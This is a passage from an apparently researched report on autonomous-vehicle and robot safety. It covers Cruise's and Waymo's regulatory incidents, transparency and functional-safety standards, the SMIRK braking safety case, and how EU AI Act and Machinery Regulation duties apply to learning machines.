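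Cruise's chief executive and most of the senior managers involved left, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. It later paid penalties of $112,500 to California over its dealings with the CPUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's employees had intended to mislead regulators. It argued mainly that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have been unlikely to send the full video to NHTSA and discuss it with city officials on the same day. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials.

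That is a reasonable argument, but the firm was working for Cruise and GM. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. It heard that some employees were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, but did not consider this proof of an earlier plan to deceive. The finding covers only Cruise's dealings with regulators, so it does not excuse what Cruise kept telling journalists.

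Federal prosecutors later reached a different result on the written reports. A company can be responsible for giving an agency a false written account even if it openly shared a video with that agency. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Most of the evidence that Waymo's cars sometimes failed to stop came from outside the company. NHTSA first investigated in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going round a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

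*Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents during the 2025 school year and wrote to federal regulators about them. Schools in Atlanta reported six more, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). These counts leave out any incidents involving school buses that nobody was watching.

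On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall for software that could make a car slow down or stop and then pass a school bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo said it had finished updating them on 17 November. It reported no collisions in the filing (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*).

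On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

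A human operator may have contributed to at least one of these errors. In Austin in early 2026, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, received help from an operator in Michigan and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to International Business Times. If the operator gave the wrong advice, better training data for the car would not have prevented the error. Investigators would need the sensor logs and the messages between the car and the operator to know what each got wrong.

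Waymo replied that it had received no citation for a school bus violation since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because many of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a count of incidents, since a citation requires someone to notice the violation and the police to act on it.

In a comparison published in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These figures cannot show whether the school-bus fault is fixed, because passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash.

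### Whether a repair has worked

NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the repair shows that the repair did not eliminate the problem. It does not show that the repair had no effect. Suppose a fleet illegally passed 10 buses in the three months before a repair and 15 in the twelve months after it. Sixty per cent of the incidents would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 3.3 to 1.25. Growth in the fleet, school holidays and closer attention from the public would all affect the count too. A better measure would be:

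violation rate = stopped school buses passed illegally ÷ stopped school buses encountered

Waymo is the obvious source for the second number because its cars record what they encounter on the road. NHTSA has not published even the total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate for either period.

Cruise could use its logs to explain one crash in detail and replay it with the new software. But it estimated that the fault would lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury only once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven a little over 5 million. At those rates, the chance of the fault causing at least one such collision in that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent.

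Road driving could not have quickly confirmed that Cruise's repair worked, either. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without a recurrence to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was below one per 10 million miles. For a fault this rare, a regulator has to rely on simulations and staged tests with many variations of the original crash. School buses are on the road every school day, so Waymo and NHTSA could measure within months whether a repair to how Waymo's cars respond to them had worked.

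### What crash-reporting rules leave out

Since 2021, an order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2023, when Cruise filed its reports, the order applied if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of a crash that caused injury or property damage. A company had to report a serious crash within a day and send an update after ten days. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days to file the first report.

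The order covers crashes, so a company does not have to report under it when a car illegally passes a school bus but hurts nobody, however dangerous the pass was. NHTSA ran into this limit in October 2023, when it opened an inquiry into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two of which it knew about only from social media. The National Academies committee's proposal that makers also report near misses would help fill this gap.

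Companies also write their own crash reports. NHTSA discovered that Cruise's description was incomplete because the agency had separately asked for the video. If companies had to submit the video and main logs with every report of a serious injury, such omissions would be easier to catch, although officials would still need time and expertise to examine the material.

California's rules also had a gap. The DMV's collision form asked for a written description, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars with a testing permit. The car that dragged the woman was operating under a deployment permit, for companies that had moved beyond testing. Cruise therefore sent the DMV only a standard accident form with insurance details, even though the crash was the most serious in its history.

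## Engineering standards for transparency and training data

Regulators need robots to keep logs they can examine, and they need written requirements to check training data against. Engineers put such requirements into technical standards, which bind a maker only when a law or contract refers to them. Transparency standards list the information each group of people should get. Standards for learned components mostly require the maker to produce a safety case, which supports claims about safety with evidence. For example, a claim that a detector misses few enough children needs evidence about which children, where and how many.

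### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

The engineers' association IEEE has a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield, Booth and colleagues helped to write the draft and describe it in *IEEE P7001* (2021). IEEE later ratified the draft, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The draft defines levels of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5, for each of five groups of people. Each level describes a feature, such as a manual or a log, and an assessor checks whether the robot or its maker provides it.

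Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to a fictional company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals.

| Group | Level chosen | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1 and 2 | Lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, cues to where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
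| Safety certifiers | 3 | A description of the system and of how the company validated it, plus a simulation |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log of sensor readings, user commands, movements and high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all of them |

The company stops at level 3 for investigators because the vacuum cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn. Level 4 would also require a log of the reasons for each high-level decision. This log is the hardest item to trust when a robot learns from data. The driving model ORION wrote reasons that matched its actions, yet it slowed just as much when researchers scrambled the words. A maker could pass the level 4 check by logging such reasons. The draft defines transparency as honest information about causes, but an assessor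 would need experiments like those on ORION to find out whether the logged reasons caused the robot's decisions.

The draft covers training data under the heading of certifiers, who at higher levels may need to know what a learning system's data contain and where they came from. It sets no requirement for what the data should contain.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot arm whose only transparency measure is a user manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to state only that a system complies, and they want makers to report a level for every group. They leave the choice of level to an ethical risk assessment, although they expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than others.

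Researchers already use the published standard as a design guide. For an experiment with a service robot, *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes giving people more information during the interaction, supported by gestures and signs. But Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which better explanations made people overconfident in a model.

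### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft specification for robots that interact with people. The recorder would hold three kinds of record:

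- one record that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details
- one record that gives the number of entries in the log and the times of the oldest and newest
- many records of operation, with fields for the position each motor was told to reach and the one it reached, sensor readings, camera frames, sound clips, commands, replies, and each decision with its reason.

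Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. A recorder that stores 36,000 entries and writes ten a second would hold only the last hour, so somebody has to secure it soon after an accident.

The draft has two weaknesses as a safeguard. First, every sensor, motor and decision field in the records of operation is optional, which makes sense for robots with different parts but would let a maker comply with an almost empty log. Second, each record ends in a non-cryptographic checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents. This reveals accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match.

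*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recommends recording the high-level decisions of the robot's AI, but a vision-language-action model such as π0 makes no separate decision to record. The most useful log for such a robot would contain the exact images and instruction it received and the version of the model it was running. Engineers could then replay the moment, change one detail at a time and see which changes alter the robot's movement.

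A recorder also leaves out what people saw and intended. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident involving a volunteer who wore a powered frame on the upper body. Volunteer investigators interviewed the wearer and witnesses and considered their testimony alongside the recorder's data. Cruise's investigators worked in a similar way, and the questions they could not settle were mostly about what people had seen or shown, which no recorder on the car would have stored.

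### Why functional safety fits learned components badly

Functional safety is the established method for keeping electronic controls from failing dangerously. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which other bodies have adapted for particular industries, such as road vehicles in ISO 26262. Engineers list the hazards, decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and assign each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The National Academies committee gives traffic lights as a possible example of level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as a possible example of level 4.

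For software, the method depends on a specification. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and test that code against the requirement. This works for a requirement such as "cut the motor's power within 0.2 seconds of the door opening", because engineers can check whether the program does so.

Nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian". A rule that describes an upright figure with two legs leaves out wheelchair users, toddlers in pushchairs and people who have fallen, and every correction makes the rule match some statues and posters too. A learned detector learns from examples instead, and no individual weight in its network corresponds to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help verify the detector either, because a typical network carries out the same calculations on every image, whether or not it finds the person.

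The method also covers mainly malfunctions. A detector can run as programmed, on undamaged hardware, and still miss a child because she looks unlike the children in its training data. ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, addresses this kind of hazard, which it calls a functional insufficiency. Under the standard, developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design where the risk is too high, and search for dangerous situations they had not thought of.

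### What the newer documents require

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. Makers derive safety requirements for the learned component and use them to set requirements for the data. They manage each dataset through a life cycle of design, collection, checking and maintenance, and monitor the component after release. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses when a subject is urgent and a full standard would take longer to agree.

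ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers functional safety and AI in all industries. As a technical report, it can describe methods but not set requirements. It sorts AI components into three classes: those that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, those that they can assess only with extra measures, and those that they have no adequate method to assess. It also discusses using a conventional safety function to protect people from an AI-controlled machine. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.

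UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. The maker must present a safety case for the whole product that also covers maintenance and the company's safety culture, and have it independently assessed. The standard includes long lists of hazards to prompt the maker to explain how it has dealt with each one or why it does not apply.

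*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, gives the most detailed procedure for assuring a single learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety argument, safety requirements, data, training, independent testing of the model, and tests in the complete system. The procedure is meant for models that finish learning before release.

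None of these documents gives a maximum miss rate for children. The maker proposes a figure and argues for it, so two makers can follow the same document and accept very different risks.

### One claim about children

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, an automatic braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one person in view.

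The claim rests on a safety requirement that the detector miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. The limit applies to single images, and a car travelling at 70 km/h has time for about 26 images over that distance. Borg and colleagues took the matching accuracy target of 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of deaths, and confirmed that it was workable for SMIRK.

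The data requirements were based on the safety requirements. The images had to show every type of pedestrian expected on the road, at distances from 10 to 100 metres and speeds up to 15 km/h, with some people partly hidden. The dataset also had to be fair with respect to gender and age. Only one of the simulator's eight suitable human figures was a child, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. He made up 12.5 per cent of the data, which is close to the under-20s' share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden (12 per cent) but well below their share of all pedestrian accidents (27 per cent).

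That percentage does not show who was in the detector's training data. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three adults and kept the boy for the final test. This made the test harder and more informative, but someone checking the fairness requirement by the overall percentage could easily conclude that the detector had been trained on children.

Engineers from a company that had not developed the detector ran the final test. Borg and colleagues report that the detector missed the child 0.81 per cent of the time within 50 metres. They divided by all images in the group, including some without a child. Dividing the 249 misses by only the 28,964 images counted as hits or misses gives 0.86 per cent. Both figures are far below 7 per cent. But the images of the child all show the same digital boy, so they are weak evidence about other children. The detector also did much worse at the edge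 of the picture, where a child running into the road first appears, and missed 22 per cent of the people there.

The complete SMIRK system braked in all 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, four of which involved a child, but the car still hit two adults who started 15 and 20 metres away. The 25 encounters were chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once.

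### The monitor that rejected the road worker

Because no test covers everything, newer safety cases often include a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the learned component is working within its limits. SMIRK's monitor compresses each camera image to a much smaller set of numbers and tries to rebuild the image from them. It learned to do this on the detector's training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly:

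error = average of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it for the rest of the encounter. This is meant to prevent emergency braking for things that are not people. Without the monitor, SMIRK exceeded its limit on false detections, mainly because it misclassified pyramids as pedestrians. The monitor reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23.

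The monitor also raised the number of missed people within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The table splits the results by figure across all distances. Most of the cases where the system missed the child were at more than 80 metres, beyond the range of SMIRK's requirements.

| Figure in the final test | Images | Missed without monitor | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male road worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
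| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The road worker accounts for 92 per cent of the additional misses. The most likely reason is his clothing, since the three adults in the training images wore casual or office clothes. Borg and colleagues label this group "male pedestrians", so a fairness audit by sex would show that the system misses 3.8 per cent of men and 0.1 per cent of women. A trade union would find it more useful to know that the monitor treats a worker in site clothing as an unfamiliar object. SMIRK braked in all four complete simulations with the worker, so the fault appeared only in the larger test. Even there, it cannot be seen from the overall miss rate, which at 3.2 per cent is still under the limit of 7.

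A monitor needs a safe action to take when it detects something unfamiliar. A factory arm can stop, but a car has no equally safe choice, because ignoring the object may kill a pedestrian and braking hard may cause a crash that the driver cannot prevent.

### A backup that does not recognise people

A backup protects people from a detector's errors only if it can act alone. SMIRK's radar cannot, because the car brakes only when both the radar and the camera system find something. If the radar misses a proportion *r* of people and the camera system a proportion *c*, and their errors are independent, the results of the two arrangements are:

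- both must agree before the machine stops: miss rate = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)
- either can stop the machine: miss rate = *r* × *c*

If two detectors each miss 1 per cent of people, the machine misses about 2 per cent when both must detect a person and 0.01 per cent when either is enough. Requiring both reduces false alarms, however, which is why designers of road vehicles are tempted to do so.

In a factory, the backup can be a laser scanner that stops the arm when anything comes too close. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in the half second an arm takes to stop, so the scanner has to react at a greater distance than that, with a margin for the arm's reach. "Stop if anything is nearer than 1.5 metres" is a complete specification, and engineers can verify the scanner by classical methods. Because the scanner does not distinguish between a child, a worker and a pallet,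 gaps in the training data do not affect it, but the arm also stops for pallets.

Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently, and dust can block the view of a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. On the road, a backup has to be more selective about when it intervenes, but it can still be separate from the main system. Volvo's emergency brake would have been a backup for Uber's software in Tempe if Uber had not switched it off.

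### How many miles would prove a car safe

Makers could in principle skip the argument and let the road decide. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. If *F* is the failure rate per mile and *C* the required confidence, the number of miles without a failure is:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *F*)

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the exact form of the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. That seemed out of reach in 2016, because 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years.

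Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its stated pace of millions of miles a week, it must have passed 275 million in July. That does not complete the proof, because the 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths. One death in a crash involving the fleet would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, about 32 times Waymo's total, to estimate a death rate as low as that of human drivers to within 20 per cent.

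Less severe outcomes are common enough to measure. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers on comparable streets. This is strong evidence that its cars are safer overall than the average driver in the cities studied, but much weaker evidence about their safety for any particular group. Waymo counted only seven crashes that injured pedestrians, too few to show how well its cars detect children.

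The total also combines many versions of the software, and a change that improves performance in most situations can worsen it in a rare one. Most importantly, Waymo collected these miles by running driverless cars among the public, so the data could not have justified the decision to start. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the dilemma of releasing imperfect cars early. The cars would improve faster, which might save more lives in the long run, but their crashes could turn the public against them. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready and uses the crash figures as a later check.

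### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

A safety case for a learned component needs evidence that machine-learning research seldom produces. The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that putting such components safely into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline. Machine-learning researchers usually start with existing data, whereas safety engineers need to specify the data first. Researchers also tend to report average accuracy, which gives little weight to rare dangers. If a child steps out from behind a parked car in one test image in 1,000, a detector that misses every such child loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The committee wants public test sets that divide a task into scenarios and list how severe the harm could be in each, but few exist for safety-critical systems.

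Methods for mathematically proving properties of neural networks so far work on small networks and small images. The committee puts them orders of magnitude short of the scale of the models that robots use for vision. Most of these proofs show only that slight changes to an image leave the answer unchanged, but a robot also has to cope with conditions such as rain and low sun. The committee does not consider it feasible to scale up existing methods to give meaningful guarantees for the large general-purpose models that many new robot policies depend on.

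Critics object that safety cases can become paperwork, written to show that a product is safe instead of to find out whether it is. In the best-known example, which did not involve machine learning, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway.

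SMIRK's safety case contains 34 items of evidence and a mismatch that a busy assessor could overlook. One requirement is that in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian more than once. In the results table, however, the limit is 3 per cent of sequences failing rather than 1 per cent, and the failure rate with the monitor running is 2.3 per cent. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but it failed this one as written. The mismatch may be only an error in the write-up. Outsiders can find it because Borg and colleagues published the requirements, results, data and model, whereas commercial makers usually share their safety cases only with their assessors.

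## What European law requires of learning machines

Two European Union laws contain most of the binding requirements for robots that learn from data. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems in all industries and has rules on training data, logs and human oversight. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers the safety of machines such as robot arms and forklifts. Makers of these machines would originally have had to follow both laws, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

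### Five articles of the AI Act

The AI Act's main requirements for products apply only to high-risk systems. Software in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a safety component, or is itself the product.
2. The law on that product requires an independent body to assess it before sale.

A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Since the 2026 amendment, software used only for purposes such as convenience or quality control does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

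The European Commission publishes the requirements online as *Article 10* (data), *Article 12* (logs), *Article 13* (information for users), *Article 14* (human oversight) and *Article 15* (accuracy and robustness). The wording of each article limits the duty it imposes. In the table, "deployer" means the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a warehouse company.

| Article | Main duty of the maker | Limits on the duty |
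|---|---|---|
| 10 | Use relevant and representative data, and look for harmful biases | "Sufficiently" representative; complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system |
| 13 | Enable the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "Sufficiently transparent"; details of how the system can explain its output "where applicable" |
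| 14 | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | "As appropriate and proportionate" |
| 15 | Make the system accurate and robust | An "appropriate level" of accuracy; "as resilient as possible" to errors |

Even the European Commission's summary of Article 10 omits these limits, describing the required data as representative and free of errors. The summary has no legal force, and no maker could guarantee that a million images all have correct labels.

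### Harmful bias, not all bias

Article 10 requires makers to examine their data for "possible biases" that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. They do not have to eliminate all bias, which would be impossible for a system that learns.

The Act does not define bias, but Article 10 refers to its consequences, so the term covers more than unequal treatment. A lack of foggy training images is a bias that affects safety, even if the detector then misses people in all groups equally often. A higher miss rate for children also counts.

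Makers must also choose data that suit the system's intended place and purpose. This gives inspectors a statement of where a correlation has to hold, which Bell and Wang found missing from much research on spurious correlations. The article is less helpful for finding shortcuts, because it requires "appropriate statistical properties" without specifying which ones. To find a shortcut like the one Xing and colleagues' robot arm learned, an inspector would have to ask how often each camera angle occurs with each task.

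Fairness audits need labels for group membership, but EU data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. Article 4a of the AI Act allows makers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give any other party access, which makes it difficult for an outside auditor to check a detector for bias by skin tone or disability. Age is not legally sensitive data, so the exception does little to address the shortage of children in test images.

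### No duty to use a readable model

None of the five articles requires a model whose workings people can understand. Under Article 13, a maker must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". If a pedestrian detector offers no explanations, its maker has nothing to describe. Leaving explanations optional is defensible, given how often explanation methods are misleading.

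Article 13 of the EU AI Act mostly requires disclosure. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. "When appropriate", they must also state how the system performs for particular groups of people and give information about the training data. The deployer receives these instructions, but Article 13 doesn't require anyone to inform a pedestrian or a worker on the warehouse floor.

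The log that Article 12 requires may not show that a detector missed a person, because a log of what the software detected would have no entry for the miss. Investigators would also need the camera images, but Article 12 does not list what a robot must record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are also insufficient where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor handovers.

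Human oversight has a similar weakness. A driver can override a brake that engages for no reason, but has no output to override when the brake fails to engage. Article 14 also requires makers to help overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automation. Awareness may not be enough to prevent that overreliance, just as Uber's rule on phones was not enough in Tempe.

Article 15 comes closest to a rule against shortcuts. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers often use "robustness" to mean how well a model copes when the data it receives in use differ from its training data, for example after a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. A model that relies on a shortcut fails when the data change in this way. But the article sets no maximum miss rate. Makers must declare their system's accuracy and the metric they used, and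 the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks. A maker could declare high overall accuracy without revealing poor results for children, unless its assessor considered separate figures for each group "appropriate".

The article's specific rule on feedback covers only systems that continue to learn after sale. A robot with a fixed policy also affects what it senses next, but only the general robustness requirement covers this feedback.

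### Which law covers which robot

An annex to the AI Act lists product laws in two sections, A and B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, but apply to those under Section B only through the laws on each type of product. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

| Robot | Main safety law | How the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply |
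|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Medical Devices Regulation | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Robot arm or forklift | Machinery Regulation | Through requirements the Commission must add by 2 August 2028 |
| Self-driving car | Vehicle type-approval law | The Commission must take them into account when writing new rules |
| Aircraft | Civil aviation regulation | The Commission must take them into account when writing new rules |

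The machinery provision is stronger than those for cars and aircraft. The Commission has to ensure by a set deadline that the machinery rules "reflect" the AI Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection. For cars and aircraft, it only has to take the requirements into account, and EU lawmakers expect the product laws in Section B to incorporate them "in due course".

Even where the AI Act applies directly, its requirements have exceptions. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers of Section A products can skip a requirement because another law already protects people equally well. A surgical robot model that first goes on sale before 2 August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting the requirements unless its maker changes the design significantly, so hospitals could be buying new units of it for years.

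### What the Machinery Regulation requires from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, requires makers to assess the risks of a machine's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must remove hazards where possible, protect people from those that remain, and tell users about any risk that is left. Errors in a machine's control logic must not lead to dangerous situations. These duties apply however the maker produced the software, so they cover a brake controlled by machine learning. If the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet a requirement fully, the machine must come as close as possible to meeting it.

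Some provisions concern machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that develops through learning:

- An independent body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have such behaviour.
- The control system must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year after collection.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

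The duty to say why a machine plans an action comes closer to requiring an explanation than anything in the five AI Act articles. But it doesn't cover cases where a braking system fails to detect a person and so plans no action. A manufacturer could also satisfy it with a plausible message unrelated to how the network reached its decision, like the reasons some driving models generate.

The recording duty is also narrow, because the data serve only to show an authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. This provision gives an injured worker or a safety representative no right to see the data.

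Authorities can also demand source code if they need it to check a machine's safety. The European Union defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand. The millions of weights in a neural network do not fit that description, although they largely determine whether the brake detects a person.

### A forklift whose brake misses a person

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), writing in Social Europe, gives the example of a forklift with an emergency brake that uses machine learning. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes and the system fails to recognise them. The driver brakes by hand just in time. Nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure, because there is no record.

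The table compares the maker's duties if it sells the forklift in 2027 with those it should have in late 2028. The last column lists what the Commission must carry over from the AI Act, though the exact wording does not exist yet.

| Subject | From 20 January 2027 | Added by 2 August 2028, if the brake is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Assess and reduce all relevant risks | Manage AI-specific risks throughout the system's life |
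| Training data | No quality requirement | Representative data, examined for harmful bias |
| Accuracy | No duty to declare a figure | An appropriate level, declared in the instructions |
| Records | Data on safety decisions, if the brake is self-evolving | Automatic logs of relevant events |
| Faults after sale | Correct or recall unsafe machines and inform authorities | Monitor the brake in use and report serious incidents |

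In 2027, the maker would already have to consider people who step out from behind boxes, since this is an obvious hazard in a warehouse. It would also have to design the forklift so that, where applicable, the warehouse company can test the brake. A test with a dummy in work clothes might reveal the fault before the forklift failed to detect a person. But one such failure would not prove that the maker had broken the law, because no law sets a maximum miss rate.

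Even in late 2028, the maker might not have to report this failure. The AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it causes actual harm, such as death or serious injury, and here the driver prevented it. American crash-reporting rules also leave out dangerous near misses.

Most of the maker's special duties depend on the word "self-evolving", which the Machinery Regulation does not define. On a narrow reading, it covers only systems that continue to learn after sale. One passage supports this reading by requiring makers to consider hazards from a machine's "intended evolution". On a broad reading, it covers any safety function produced by machine learning, including a network that never changes after training.

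If the narrow reading is right and the brake uses a fixed network, the forklift's maker can assess its own product. The brake then does not meet the second condition for a high-risk system, so the requirements of August 2028 would not apply to it. A maker that wants to avoid those requirements has a serious argument for the narrow reading, although lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this result, since the new requirements would then cover few machines.

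The same detector could face different rules if a supplier sold it separately from the forklift. Devices that detect people are on a list of products that need an outside assessment unless the maker follows official standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. European Union lawmakers indicated that a product can still contain a high-risk system even if its maker can avoid outside assessment by following those standards.

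### The dispute over the exemption

Lawmakers moved machinery because they thought the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a maker might have to assess an AI component under the first law and then the complete machine under the second. According to the ETUC, parts of the machinery industry lobbied for simpler compliance as a way to make European companies more competitive.

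For products in Section A, the AI Act makes its requirements part of the assessment the product already needs, so the argument about two assessments is weaker than it sounds. The ETUC points out that the Act had ways to prevent duplication, and European Union lawmakers themselves wrote in the amendment that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them".

Industry's stronger argument is that the rules are inconsistent. For example, the Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as a part sold separately, while the AI Act's definition can also include software built into a machine. One law with one set of standards would be easier to follow, but the amendment only partly achieves this because makers still need the AI Act to work out whether their system is high-risk.

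The ETUC mainly objects that workers will have no equivalent protection until the new requirements apply. The ETUC is right that the Machinery Regulation has no rules on the quality or bias of training data. But the same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for all products by a year, to 2 August 2028, so machinery makers would have had until then even if machinery had not been moved.

If the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements will not apply to machinery after that date until the Commission's text takes effect, although they would have applied without the move. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object to the text and can extend this by another two. The Commission therefore has to adopt it by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. In August 2026, EUROGIP described the text as still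 to come and said that the real effect would depend on its content.

Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for high-risk AI, makers can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will then presume that their machines meet the corresponding safety requirements. The ETUC replies that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace one. This is correct for training data, because until the Commission adds a requirement, a maker that ignores a standard on biased data breaks no specific rule, though it must still make the machine safe.

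The Commission has to reflect the AI Act's duties for makers, but not the duties of deployers in Article 26. That article requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Employers would still have to consult forklift drivers about new technology under general EU law on safety at work, but the drivers would lose a protection written specifically for AI, even if the Commission carried over everything it has to.
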